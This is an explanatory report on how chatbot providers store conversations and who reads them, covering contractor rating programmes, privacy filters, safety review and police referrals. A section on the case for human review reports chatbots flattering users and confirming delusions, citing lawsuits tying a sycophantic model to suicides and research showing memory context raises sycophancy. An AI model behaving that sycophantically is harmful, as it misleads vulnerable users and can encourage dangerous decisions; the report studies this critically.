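# Who reads conversations with AI chatbots, what users are told, and how this affects their trust

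## What a chatbot provider stores and why access to it is a question of trust

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries on a conversation in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Hundreds of millions of people use them for homework and computer code, but also to discuss medical symptoms, debts and quarrels at home. The company that runs the chatbot, its provider, keeps a record of the conversation on its servers. Employees, outside contractors and, in some circumstances, courts and the police can read that record. Users can't see who these readers are, so their decision to type freely depends partly on whether they trust them.

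### What the provider keeps

The stored record, or chat log, contains much more than the words on the screen. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and settings of five chatbot services as of February 2026. He lists the user's messages, the replies, uploaded files and voice recordings; technical and account data (device, IP address, rough location, time); the "memory" in which some chatbots store facts about a user for later conversations; and the flags that automatic filters attach when a message looks dangerous. Such a log can identify a user even if they never typed their name.

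OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (updated September 10, 2026) adds some items specific to ChatGPT. OpenAI collects data from other services a user connects, and the device's address book if the user links it. It also collects a history of the ads that people on the free and low-priced Go plans view or engage with.

Those terms apply to consumer accounts. When a firm buys ChatGPT for its staff, or builds its own product on OpenAI's models, a contract between OpenAI and the firm governs the content instead. The firm's administrators can also open employees' conversations on staff accounts.

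Retention is how long a provider keeps a log, including after the user deletes it. As of September 2026, OpenAI promises to remove deleted conversations within 30 days, and it automatically removes "temporary chats" on the same schedule. It keeps material longer where the law requires it or for safety and security reasons. Deletion also does not remove conversations that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, which can happen when a user allows training.

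De-identification means removing names, account numbers and similar details from a log. The person may still be recognisable from context, such as the combination of a rare illness, a small town and an employer.

The training opt-out is a setting that lets people tell a provider not to use their conversations to improve its models. Christakis found that all five services trained on consumer chats by default, so users who object have to change the setting themselves. Opting out of training does not rule out human readers. OpenAI lists monitoring content for fraud and misuse as a separate purpose, and all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations.

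### Insiders, outsiders and the firms in between

Much of the confusion about who a chatbot provider shares data with comes from service providers, which sit between the provider and third parties. A service provider is an outside firm that handles chat logs on the chatbot provider's instructions. European law calls it a processor. It might host the servers, answer customer complaints or employ the people who rate the chatbot's replies. A third party is anyone other than the chatbot provider and its service providers who obtains a log, such as a court, an opponent in a lawsuit, a government or an advertiser.

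All five companies in Christakis's comparison promise in some form not to sell conversations, and he accepts these promises as genuine. However, the promises do not prevent sharing with service providers, because those firms work on the company's instructions and do not buy the conversations. He found that users typically cannot tell which service providers may see their conversations, or under what safeguards.

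Policies are also limited as evidence because they document what access is permitted. OpenAI's policy allows vendors of "support and safety services" to receive personal data, but readers can't tell from it how many people at those vendors open conversations, or how often. Evidence that someone actually read a conversation usually has to come from court papers, a company's admission or workers who talk to journalists.

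### Trust in whom, and for what

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party based on beliefs about its competence, goodwill and honesty. For a chatbot provider, competence is largely the ability to keep conversation logs secure from people who should not have them. Goodwill is strained when the user's interest in privacy conflicts with the company's interest in training data or advertising revenue. Honesty means that what the company tells users matches what it does. A user can rate the same provider differently on each, for instance by believing that its engineers are excellent but its notices are evasive.

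Distrust of the provider is separate from distrust of the chatbot's answers. Someone may doubt that ChatGPT has the right dosage for a medicine but not care who sees the question, or rely on the answer but leave out anything that could identify them. A survey that asks only whether people "trust AI" does not distinguish the two. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and asked about inaccurate information and misused personal information in separate questions.

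Trust as an attitude, which people report to researchers, also differs from trusting behaviour, which is what they type, withhold, delete or switch off. In the same survey, most respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Disclosure is weak evidence of trust, so this does not show that their stated concern was hollow. Someone who cannot afford a doctor may type in a symptom while fully expecting the company to read it, because they value the answer more than secrecy.

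### Contextual integrity

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. This differs from the views people often hold of privacy as secrecy or as control over one's data. For example, patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer, but they expect the doctor to pass some of them on to a specialist, so doing so does not violate their privacy.

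Tran and colleagues set out five parameters for analysing a flow of information: the type of data, the subject (whom the data is about), the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. A change in any of these creates a privacy problem if it breaks the norms of the original setting, even if the information was never secret.

A woman might tell a chatbot that she has found blood in her urine and ask whether it can wait until after a holiday. Weeks later, a contractor hired to rate the chatbot's replies might read the exchange.

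| Parameter | She asks the chatbot | The contractor reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | A symptom | The same symptom, with the surrounding conversation |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The provider |
| Recipient | The provider's automated system | A worker at a service provider |
| Transmission principle | She wants medical guidance | She accepted general terms at sign-up; the provider wants to improve its product |

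The symptom and the person are the same in both columns. Only the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle have changed, so any breach must come from those changes. It makes no difference whether she also told her sister about the blood. If the provider had asked whether a reviewer could see this particular conversation, however, and she had agreed, the same contractor reading it might be unobjectionable. The case would also change if she had been describing her son's symptom, because the subject would then be someone who never accepted any terms.

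Contextual integrity is weak here because it needs an established norm to measure the flow of information against. Medicine has old and fairly clear norms. A conversation with a chatbot resembles a medical consultation in some ways, but it also resembles a web search or a diary, and the norms for those differ. A provider could argue that companies have used customers' data to improve online services for decades, and that having a reviewer read a de-identified log continues that practice. Christakis gives a reason to doubt this argument. He says people confide in chatbots as they would in a professional or a friend, although nothing like professional secrecy binds the company. Contextual integrity shows that users bring expectations from one setting while providers write their rules for another, but it cannot settle by itself which setting's norms should apply.

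### The voice assistants of 2019

Before chatbots became popular, the technology industry faced a similar dispute over voice assistants, the programs that answer spoken commands through a phone or home speaker. These assistants wait for a wake word, such as "Hey Google", and then record what follows. They also start recording when they mistake another sound for the wake word. The contractor who described Apple's system to journalists said the sound of a zip often set it off.

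The first report, in April 2019, was about Alexa, Amazon's assistant. According to Bloomberg Law's *Is Anyone Listening to You on Alexa?* (2019), Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to recordings from customers' homes and offices, and to transcribe and annotate them to improve the software. The team included contractors and full-time staff in places such as Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, according to the summary of the investigation in Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*

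In July VRT NWS, the newsroom of the Flemish public broadcaster, obtained Google Assistant recordings for its report *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. A worker at a Google subcontractor showed the journalists the system he used, and they listened to more than a thousand clips. In 153 of them, nobody had given the command that activates the Assistant. These included bedroom conversations, family rows and business calls. The journalists heard only what their source could show them, so these figures don't establish how often the product records by mistake.

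Their more lasting finding was that people could still be identified from the recordings after Google had replaced each user name with a serial number. The journalists used addresses and other details they heard in the clips to find the speakers and play the recordings back to them. One couple recognised their son and grandchild. The reviewers sometimes identified people unintentionally, because the job required them to look up the spelling of unfamiliar names and companies on Google or Facebook.

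The Guardian followed on July 26 with an account from an anonymous contractor who graded recordings from Siri, Apple's assistant. The contractor described hearing patients talk with their doctors, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. The contractor is the only source for these details, but Apple confirmed to the newspaper that people reviewed recordings. It said that reviewers heard less than 1% of daily activations and that it did not link requests to the user's Apple ID. Apple had not stated in its consumer privacy documents that humans listened, and VRT NWS found the same omission in Google's terms.

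The companies reacted within weeks. Data protection authorities in Hamburg, Ireland and Britain were by then asking questions, as Drozdiak and Turner (2019) reported in *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy*. Facebook, which had a similar programme, paused it, according to Fortune (2019). The three assistant makers chose noticeably different remedies:

- Amazon kept its review going and added an opt-out to the settings menu of the Alexa app, as described in Bloomberg's *Amazon Gives Option to Disable Human Review on Alexa* (2019).
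- Apple suspended grading and apologised. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), Apple announced that it would stop keeping audio by default, that people would hear recordings only from users who opted in, and that those people would be Apple employees. It continued to use computer-generated transcripts.
- Google paused transcription worldwide and also apologised. Under the changes in Google's *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, existing users had to reconfirm their audio setting before reviewers could hear them again, and the setting now mentioned human reviewers.

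Amazon's remedy required the least change from the company, because people could still review the recordings of any user who never opened the settings menu. Apple's was the strictest about voice recordings but not about text, which is most of what a chatbot collects.

The lawsuits took much longer. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to American owners of Siri devices whose confidential conversations it had obtained or shared with third parties through accidental activation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). Payments of up to $20 per device, for up to five devices, began to arrive on January 23, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *$95M Payout*.

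Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of recording private conversations and using them to target advertising, but it denies wrongdoing (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). A judge gave final approval on October 13, 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims, and Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, expects payments of roughly $18 to $56 for buyers of Google devices and $2 to $10 for people whose conversations the assistant recorded by mistake. The outcry had been about sharing recordings with human reviewers, but the court had refused earlier in the case to let users sue as a class over that practice.

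Amazon kept litigating, and on March 31, 2026 the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the consumer-protection claim (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge assumed that Amazon's disclosures about retaining and reviewing accidental recordings had been misleading for some of the period, but ruled against the plaintiffs for two reasons. First, undisputed evidence showed that no human had reviewed the accidental recordings tied to their accounts. Second, they offered no evidence that they had ever read the disclosures, so they could not show that being misled by them had caused a loss. The second reason is a problem for anyone who wants to challenge misleading privacy notices in court, because hardly anyone reads them.

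Some individual wiretap claims survived, but only over accidental recordings of people who lived with an Alexa device that someone else had registered. The judge reasoned that, under Washington law, a person who deliberately speaks to a machine that works by recording implicitly consents to the recording. A typed message to a chatbot looks much more like that than like an overheard conversation, but the judge's reasoning covered only the recording itself, not how the company later stores or processes it. The plaintiffs asked him in April 2026 to restore the class claim, and Amazon was opposing the request in mid-May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

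## How conversations reach people who rate the chatbot's replies

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published details of Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. This is improvement review, in which people read conversations to make the model better, as distinct from safety review, in which people read a conversation because something in it looked dangerous. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several real prompts, as well as an interview with someone who works with the prompts. OpenAI confirmed to Cox that conversations reach contractors, so there is evidence that people do read ChatGPT conversations, beyond a policy that allows it.

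### What the contractors see

The contractors choose tasks from a dashboard. Each task shows them a prompt that a real user typed, and sometimes the whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt, an overview of what the person has previously tried to use ChatGPT for. In some cases the summary includes where the person may live and other personal context. A contractor who opens one conversation may therefore learn about the user's other conversations that nobody selected for review.

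Some users clearly didn't expect a human reader. Cox saw prompts in which people asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. To protect his source, he doesn't quote any of the prompts, so readers can't judge how intimate a typical task is.

Outsiders know much less about how a conversation gets onto the dashboard. A random sample would spread the risk evenly across conversations, but one weighted towards health or grief would expose the people with the most to lose. Users can also add a conversation to the pool by accident. At least two of the five services that Christakis compared in February 2026 let a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down override the training opt-out for the entire conversation.

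The share of conversations that contractors read is unknown too. It can't be calculated from the number of contractors alone, because the total depends on how many tasks each person completes. Two ChatGPT users who proposed a class action in September 2026 allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

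### Who the contractors are

Eight days after the first report, Cox (2026) used more internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects to describe the wider workforce in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, though some may do work other than reading users' conversations.

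Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. Mercor is a service provider in the sense used in the previous section. The user has accepted OpenAI's terms, but the person reading the conversation works for another company, which the user has probably never heard of.

A conversation may also have more than one reader. Some contractors check the work of others, partly to catch those who use AI to do their rating. In the Slack channels where contractors ask each other for advice, many post an example and ask whether AI wrote it. It is unclear how much of the user's own text those posts include.

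OpenAI's projects ban AI tools to protect the quality of the ratings. The ban also matters for privacy, because a contractor who pasted a user's conversation into another company's chatbot would be giving it to a company that neither the user nor OpenAI had chosen. Contractors who check others' work are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation. Yet one contractor told Cox that they see people use AI "all the time", and that getting caught is the quickest way to lose the job. The rule-breaking suggests that some conversations may have reached other companies' chatbots, but Cox did not document a case.

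### How they score the replies

For each task, the contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated for that prompt. According to one of the guides that Cox saw, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also train ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less inclined to flatter users or agree with whatever they say.

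Companies commonly use such ratings to improve the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a second model to predict which replies the raters would prefer, then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that the second model scores its replies higher. The second model learns from a limited number of human ratings and can then score new replies, so raters do not have to read every user's conversations.

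Raters have to read closely because they must work out the user's intent before they can judge whether a reply fits it, and the details that reveal that intent are often personal. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to word a message to an estranged brother will get a better reply if they explain what the quarrel was about, and the rater needs the same explanation to judge the reply. If OpenAI removed everything personal from the prompt, the rating would be much less useful.

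### What Privacy Filter removes

OpenAI told Cox that it runs users' conversations through a version of Privacy Filter before contractors receive them. Privacy Filter is a small AI model that finds personal details in text so that other software can mask them. Under their guide, contractors must also escalate any task that contains personal information, but by then at least one person has already read it.

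In April 2026 OpenAI released a version of the filter that anyone can download and test. It looks for eight kinds of detail:

- names of private individuals
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web addresses that are private or identify someone
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- passwords and other secrets

The filter first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it estimates how likely the token is to belong to one of the eight categories and to start, continue or end a detail of that kind. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the filter less likely to mask only half of a phone number. In OpenAI's example, the filter takes an email signed by Maya Chen and replaces her name, phone number and email address, a launch date and a file number with placeholders.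 The rest of the message stays readable.

OpenAI reports that, on a standard benchmark of artificial texts, the filter finds 98% of personal details (recall), and 94% of the items it marks are personal details (precision).

A filter that finds 98% of details can still miss some when a conversation contains many. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 98% chance of finding each detail and that its misses are independent. In a conversation with ten details, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

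Recall was much lower in some of the harder tests that OpenAI (2026) published in the model card, the technical document that accompanies the filter. One set of tests examined how much the filter relies on clues in the surrounding text. In some examples the clue came first, as in "this is my home landline number" followed by the digits. In others it came afterwards, or there was no clue.

| Type of detail | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
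|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight categories | 86% | 71% | 58% |

These were short, artificial sentences in English, so the percentages aren't direct estimates of error rates in real conversations. The weakness they expose is still relevant to chat, because people typing quickly often give a street or a date without any word that labels it.

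Some users are also more exposed than others. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions. In a test on languages that were rare or absent in its training data, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese. The filter also misses a number more often the further it appears from the text that explains it, such as when a user says early on that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account and gives the account number much later.

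All these results describe the public version. OpenAI internally uses a fine-tuned version, which it has trained further on examples suited to its own purposes. On a set of artificial medical and legal questions, the public version found 80% of the personal details, and only 41% of what it marked was correct. The second figure was low partly because the test counted only details about the person asking the question. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the available examples, both figures rose to 96%. The version that OpenAI uses for Project Lily could therefore be far better, but the model card gives no error rate for it.

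OpenAI recommends keeping human review alongside the filter for medical, legal and financial text. This is sensible for a hospital checking its own records before sharing them, but awkward for a chatbot provider, because someone would have to read the unmasked conversation to see what the filter had missed.

### Recognising someone from context

Even if OpenAI's filter caught every detail in its eight categories, it would still leave a lot of information about the user. OpenAI designed it to prioritise identifiers and often to preserve context only loosely tied to a person. None of the categories covers illness, occupation, family or country of birth. A combination of several of these can be rare enough to single someone out, even if each is common.

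A simple formula shows how quickly this happens. If the traits are independent of one another, the number of people in a population who would be expected to share all of them is:

expected matches = population × frequency of trait 1 × frequency of trait 2 × …

A hypothetical user asks ChatGPT for help with a complaint to her employer. The memory summary includes her city, which has 200,000 adults. In the conversation she mentions that she is a schoolteacher (1 adult in 200), has twins (1 in 50) and was born in Portugal (1 in 100). At these rates, which are also hypothetical, the city would have 1,000 teachers, 20 of them with twins, and the expected number of those born in Portugal would be 0.2. Since the user herself exists, she is probably the only person in the city who fits.

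Real traits are often not independent. If the city has a Portuguese-language school, 1 teacher in 20 might come from Portugal instead of 1 in 100. The expected number of matches would then be 1, five times the original estimate, and the description would be less revealing than multiplication suggests. If Portuguese immigrants in the city rarely became teachers, the description would be more revealing than multiplication suggests. The formula is a rough guide to how identifying a set of details is, and it can be badly wrong for a particular person.

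Even when a description fits only one person, the reader still has to find out who that is, perhaps through a school's staff page or a social media profile. Flemish journalists did this kind of work in 2019 to find speakers from their Google Assistant recordings, but most contractors have no reason to do it. The danger is greater when the contractor already knows the user, because a colleague or former neighbour could recognise her from the story alone.

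### The odds for a heavy user

A provider might point out that its contractors read only a tiny fraction of all conversations. That can be true and still leave a frequent user with a substantial chance of having at least one conversation read. If the provider picks each conversation independently with probability s, the chance that it picks at least one of a person's n conversations is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

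Suppose OpenAI randomly selects one conversation in 10,000 for people to rate. This rate is invented, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the real one. Someone who has had ten conversations would have about a 0.1% chance that at least one was selected. The chance rises to about 9.5% after 1,000 conversations, which takes about a year at three a day, and to 63% after 10,000.

A hypothetical rate of one in 10,000 conversations sent to contractors is at least compatible with a workforce of hundreds. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each had one conversation in a given week, contractors would receive 90,000 conversations, or 180 each for a team of 500.

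The formula assumes that every conversation is equally likely to be picked. If OpenAI favours certain topics, or users with long histories, some people's chances are higher than the formula gives and others' are lower. The formula also counts only the conversations that a contractor opens. It therefore understates how much a heavy user reveals when a memory summary appears above the prompt, because the summary tells the contractor something about the rest of the user's history.

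### How the five services compare

All five services in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read conversations, but the evidence about how they use that right varies considerably. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve Claude. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, it does so for users who switch the relevant setting on, and it removes account identifiers first. Some users may have made a less deliberate choice than "switch on" suggests, since Christakis counted Claude among the services that train on consumer conversations by default. Removing account identifiers also does less than Privacy Filter is meant to do, because users can type their own names or addresses into a conversation. Anthropic may mask such details too, but it does not promise this in its statement.

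Google is the most open of the five about the practice. Gemini shows users a notice that people review some saved chats, and in February 2026 it was the only one of the five services with a warning about reviewers in its interface. For xAI's Grok and for DeepSeek, a Chinese service, Christakis's comparison shows only that the companies allow themselves to use human reviewers. This doesn't show that they review less than OpenAI, whose practice is better documented largely because someone leaked the documents.

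The services also differ in how long they keep conversations. Christakis found that Google can keep a Gemini conversation for up to three years after the user deletes it if a reviewer has read it. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, but deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period.

OpenAI's position is less clear. As the previous section described, it promises to remove deleted conversations within 30 days, but not those it has already de-identified and separated from the account. The conversations in Project Lily carry no username and have gone through Privacy Filter, so they may well fall under this exception. If they do, the copy that a contractor rated could remain after the user deleted the conversation, and so could the contractor's written summary of what the user wanted. The user would have no way of knowing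 that the summary existed.

### Contractors and Meta AI

Before Project Lily, a similar case involved chatbots from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) covered reports that Meta's contractors had come across private information in users' conversations with the chatbots. Meta told Fortune that it works with contractors to improve its training data, deliberately limits what personal information they see, and instructs them on how to handle any they encounter.

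Meta made an exception for projects on "AI personalization", which aim to adapt the chatbot's replies to the individual. Contractors on those projects may access certain personal information, because a rater has to know something about a person to judge whether a reply suits them. This is probably also why OpenAI's contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's memories.

Personalisation therefore conflicts with de-identification. As chatbots remember more about their users, raters need more personal context to evaluate the replies, and masking names and phone numbers protects users less. Meta's chatbot poses a further risk because it is built into social networks where many people use their real names and publish photographs of their families. A contractor who learned a few facts from a conversation could easily look for the user there.

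### The case for human review

Providers have a serious argument for having people read real conversations, and sycophancy is the best example of why. A chatbot that agrees too readily can encourage a bad decision or confirm a delusion. Several lawsuits allege that a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. A company that released such a model without looking at how it treated real people would deserve criticism for that too.

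Evidence also suggests that sycophancy is hard to detect without realistic conversations. Researchers had often studied it by giving a model a single question with no history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) instead tested models with two weeks of conversation history from 38 users. Models with information about the user were generally more likely to agree with what the user said. Memory profiles had the largest effect, increasing sycophancy by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

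Context alone explains part of the result, since Meta's Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even when the context was artificial. Calacci also found that mirroring of a user's viewpoint increased only when the model could accurately infer that viewpoint from the conversation. Calacci calls for evaluations based on real interactions because tests made up of isolated questions would miss much of this. A rater who sees the memory summary next to the reply can more easily notice when ChatGPT is telling the user what they want to hear.

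The ratings may not be good enough to justify the intrusion, since users give up the same privacy whether or not contractors rate carefully. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so careless rating can make a chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI tries to counter this with guides that tell contractors what to look for, but the guides only work if contractors follow them. One person who has trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they pay no attention and choose replies at random, or deliberately pick the worst one. This is a single anonymous account, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is.

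The need for real conversations also doesn't mean that users must be unaware of the reader. Calacci found large effects with only 38 users. A provider could recruit a much larger group, explain that contractors would read their conversations, and pay them for it. But people who know about the reader may leave out the conversations in which sycophancy does most harm, such as those about suicide, an affair or a growing conviction that the neighbours are spying on them. A provider that relied entirely on volunteers might end up with a chatbot that behaves well on recipes and cover letters but is untested on the subjects where users are most vulnerable.

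## How flagged conversations reach safety staff and the police

The contractors on Project Lily are not supposed to know whose conversation they are reading. Safety reviewers need to be able to identify users, because they may have to close a user's account and, in some cases, tell the police who the user is. They also see a different mix of conversations, since software picks out the ones that look dangerous. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a worker, Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living, and her tiny team at OpenAI, which cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

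### From an automated flag to a ban

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), published on April 28, is the company's fullest description of the process. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat", and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.

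When the software flags something, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and patterns in the user's behaviour over time, so one alarming message can lead a reviewer to much more of the user's history. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small share of cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria and may decide to contact the police.

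A ban and a police report are separate decisions. OpenAI says that most bans for violence involve only the company and the user. Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page (updated May 4, 2026) says the company "may" notify them of its reasons. The page mentions notifying only people OpenAI takes action against, so someone whose conversation a reviewer reads and dismisses as harmless may never learn that it was read.

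### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

Serious threats are rare, and this makes even a very accurate detector wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that users have 100 million conversations, of which 100 contain a real threat. The detector catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
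|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million | 99,999,900 |

The share of flagged conversations that contain a real threat is:

99 ÷ (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. But because harmless conversations outnumber threats by a million to one, it flags about a thousand harmless conversations for every real threat.

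A detector is more likely to make mistakes about users who mention violence for innocent reasons, such as a crime novelist, a woman repeating her ex-husband's threats, or a new mother frightened by unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby. When it flags them, a stranger reads some of the most sensitive things they have typed.

If the company sent every flagged conversation straight to the police, officers would receive a thousand false reports for each real one. Human reviewers are needed to prevent that, but they can only clear an innocent user by reading the conversation. Reviewing 100,000 conversations at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or a week's work for about 200 people.

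The reviewers would have to be extremely accurate too. If they cleared 99% of the harmless conversations and recognised 95% of the threats, the police would receive about 1,000 reports on innocent people and 94 on dangerous ones. Reviewers would have to clear 99.9% of the harmless conversations to make the two groups roughly equal.

A company could set the detector to flag fewer conversations, which would spare more innocent users but miss more threats. It would also struggle to measure how often either error happens. In the example, every conversation is either a threat or harmless, but someone who writes about killing a colleague may not know whether they mean it.

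### How OpenAI's test for calling the police changed

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about people in emotional distress that drew wide attention to its practice of reporting users. According to the post, a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. If the team finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may" refer the case to the police.

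The April 2026 post is firmer, stating that OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It omits the word "may" and the requirement that the harm be serious and physical, although that could be looser drafting.

More importantly, OpenAI has changed the evidence that reviewers need. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on February 26 that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now also help to assess difficult cases.

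She said only that the work with experts dated from "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

Users can learn little from the phrase "imminent and credible" about which accounts OpenAI would report. O'Leary used nearly the same words for the threshold OpenAI applied in June 2025, when it decided not to report the account of someone who later committed a mass killing. The newer criteria are worded almost the same way, but she wrote that OpenAI would report that account under them.

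The police can also request data without waiting for OpenAI to contact them. They normally need a legal order, but under a policy in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI may hand over data without one in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. The officer must explain why there is no time to get an order and how the data would prevent the harm. OpenAI usually notifies users before giving their data to a government, but may not do so if telling them could put someone in danger.

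### Why self-harm is different

In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The April 2026 post likewise mentions police referrals only for harm to others.

People still read some conversations about suicide. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI may alert them if its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parents receive only what they need to keep the teenager safe and can't open the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if the adult seemed to need support.

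The distinction makes sense when only the user is in danger. It is harder to apply to someone who plans to kill a former partner and then himself, or who is so deluded that nobody can tell whom he might hurt. The emergency policy also covers danger to "a person", without excluding the user, so an officer searching for a suicidal man could ask for his conversations even though OpenAI would not have volunteered them.

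### What happens after a report

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend, according to a Korean news report by Park (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre and shooting her if she rejected him. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and alerted the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

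He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. A reviewer who sees only the conversation can't check such a claim, but the police can. That is an argument for telling them, though they may then begin investigating because of a boast.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI alerted law enforcement agencies more than 200 times, and it cited a case in Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The details reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) are less reassuring. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that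 OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had raised the subject of violence himself or was answering a question.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's published terms leave more to the company's judgment. Since July 8, 2026, its consumer privacy policy has allowed it to share conversations with the police on its own initiative and without a court order, based on a "good faith belief", according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Anthropic Usage Policy*, Anthropic's Safeguards Team may also review what users type, and the company can slow, suspend or end their access.

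The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) gives some evidence of how Anthropic uses these powers. It draws on records of at least nine police reports that Anthropic filed during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five of the reports concerned threats users made in conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. This looks like a lower threshold than OpenAI's, which requires a credible risk. However, the Focal is a small local outlet, and companies may be quicker to report threats against their own employees than against strangers.

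Bans are much more common than police reports. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals. The low rate is weak evidence that the other bans were right, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

### The backlash of August 2025

OpenAI's August 2025 post was mostly about how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, but many readers focused on the passage about the police. Storyboard18 described users as rattled because they had believed no human saw their conversations. Al-Sibai collected the objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. They came mainly from people commenting online, so they show what critics feared but not how many users agreed.

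Many objected to sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis. "Ah yes involve the police," wrote the novelist John Darnielle. "That'll surely help." Police often lack training in calming people in crisis, and earlier that year they had killed a man whose delusions involved a chatbot.

Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would learn where a user was, and how it would stop "swatting", in which someone impersonates a victim and makes threats so that armed police go to the victim's home. OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about lawyers who use AI, since criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes. Others expected government pressure to expand the monitoring, as they believed it had at other technology companies.

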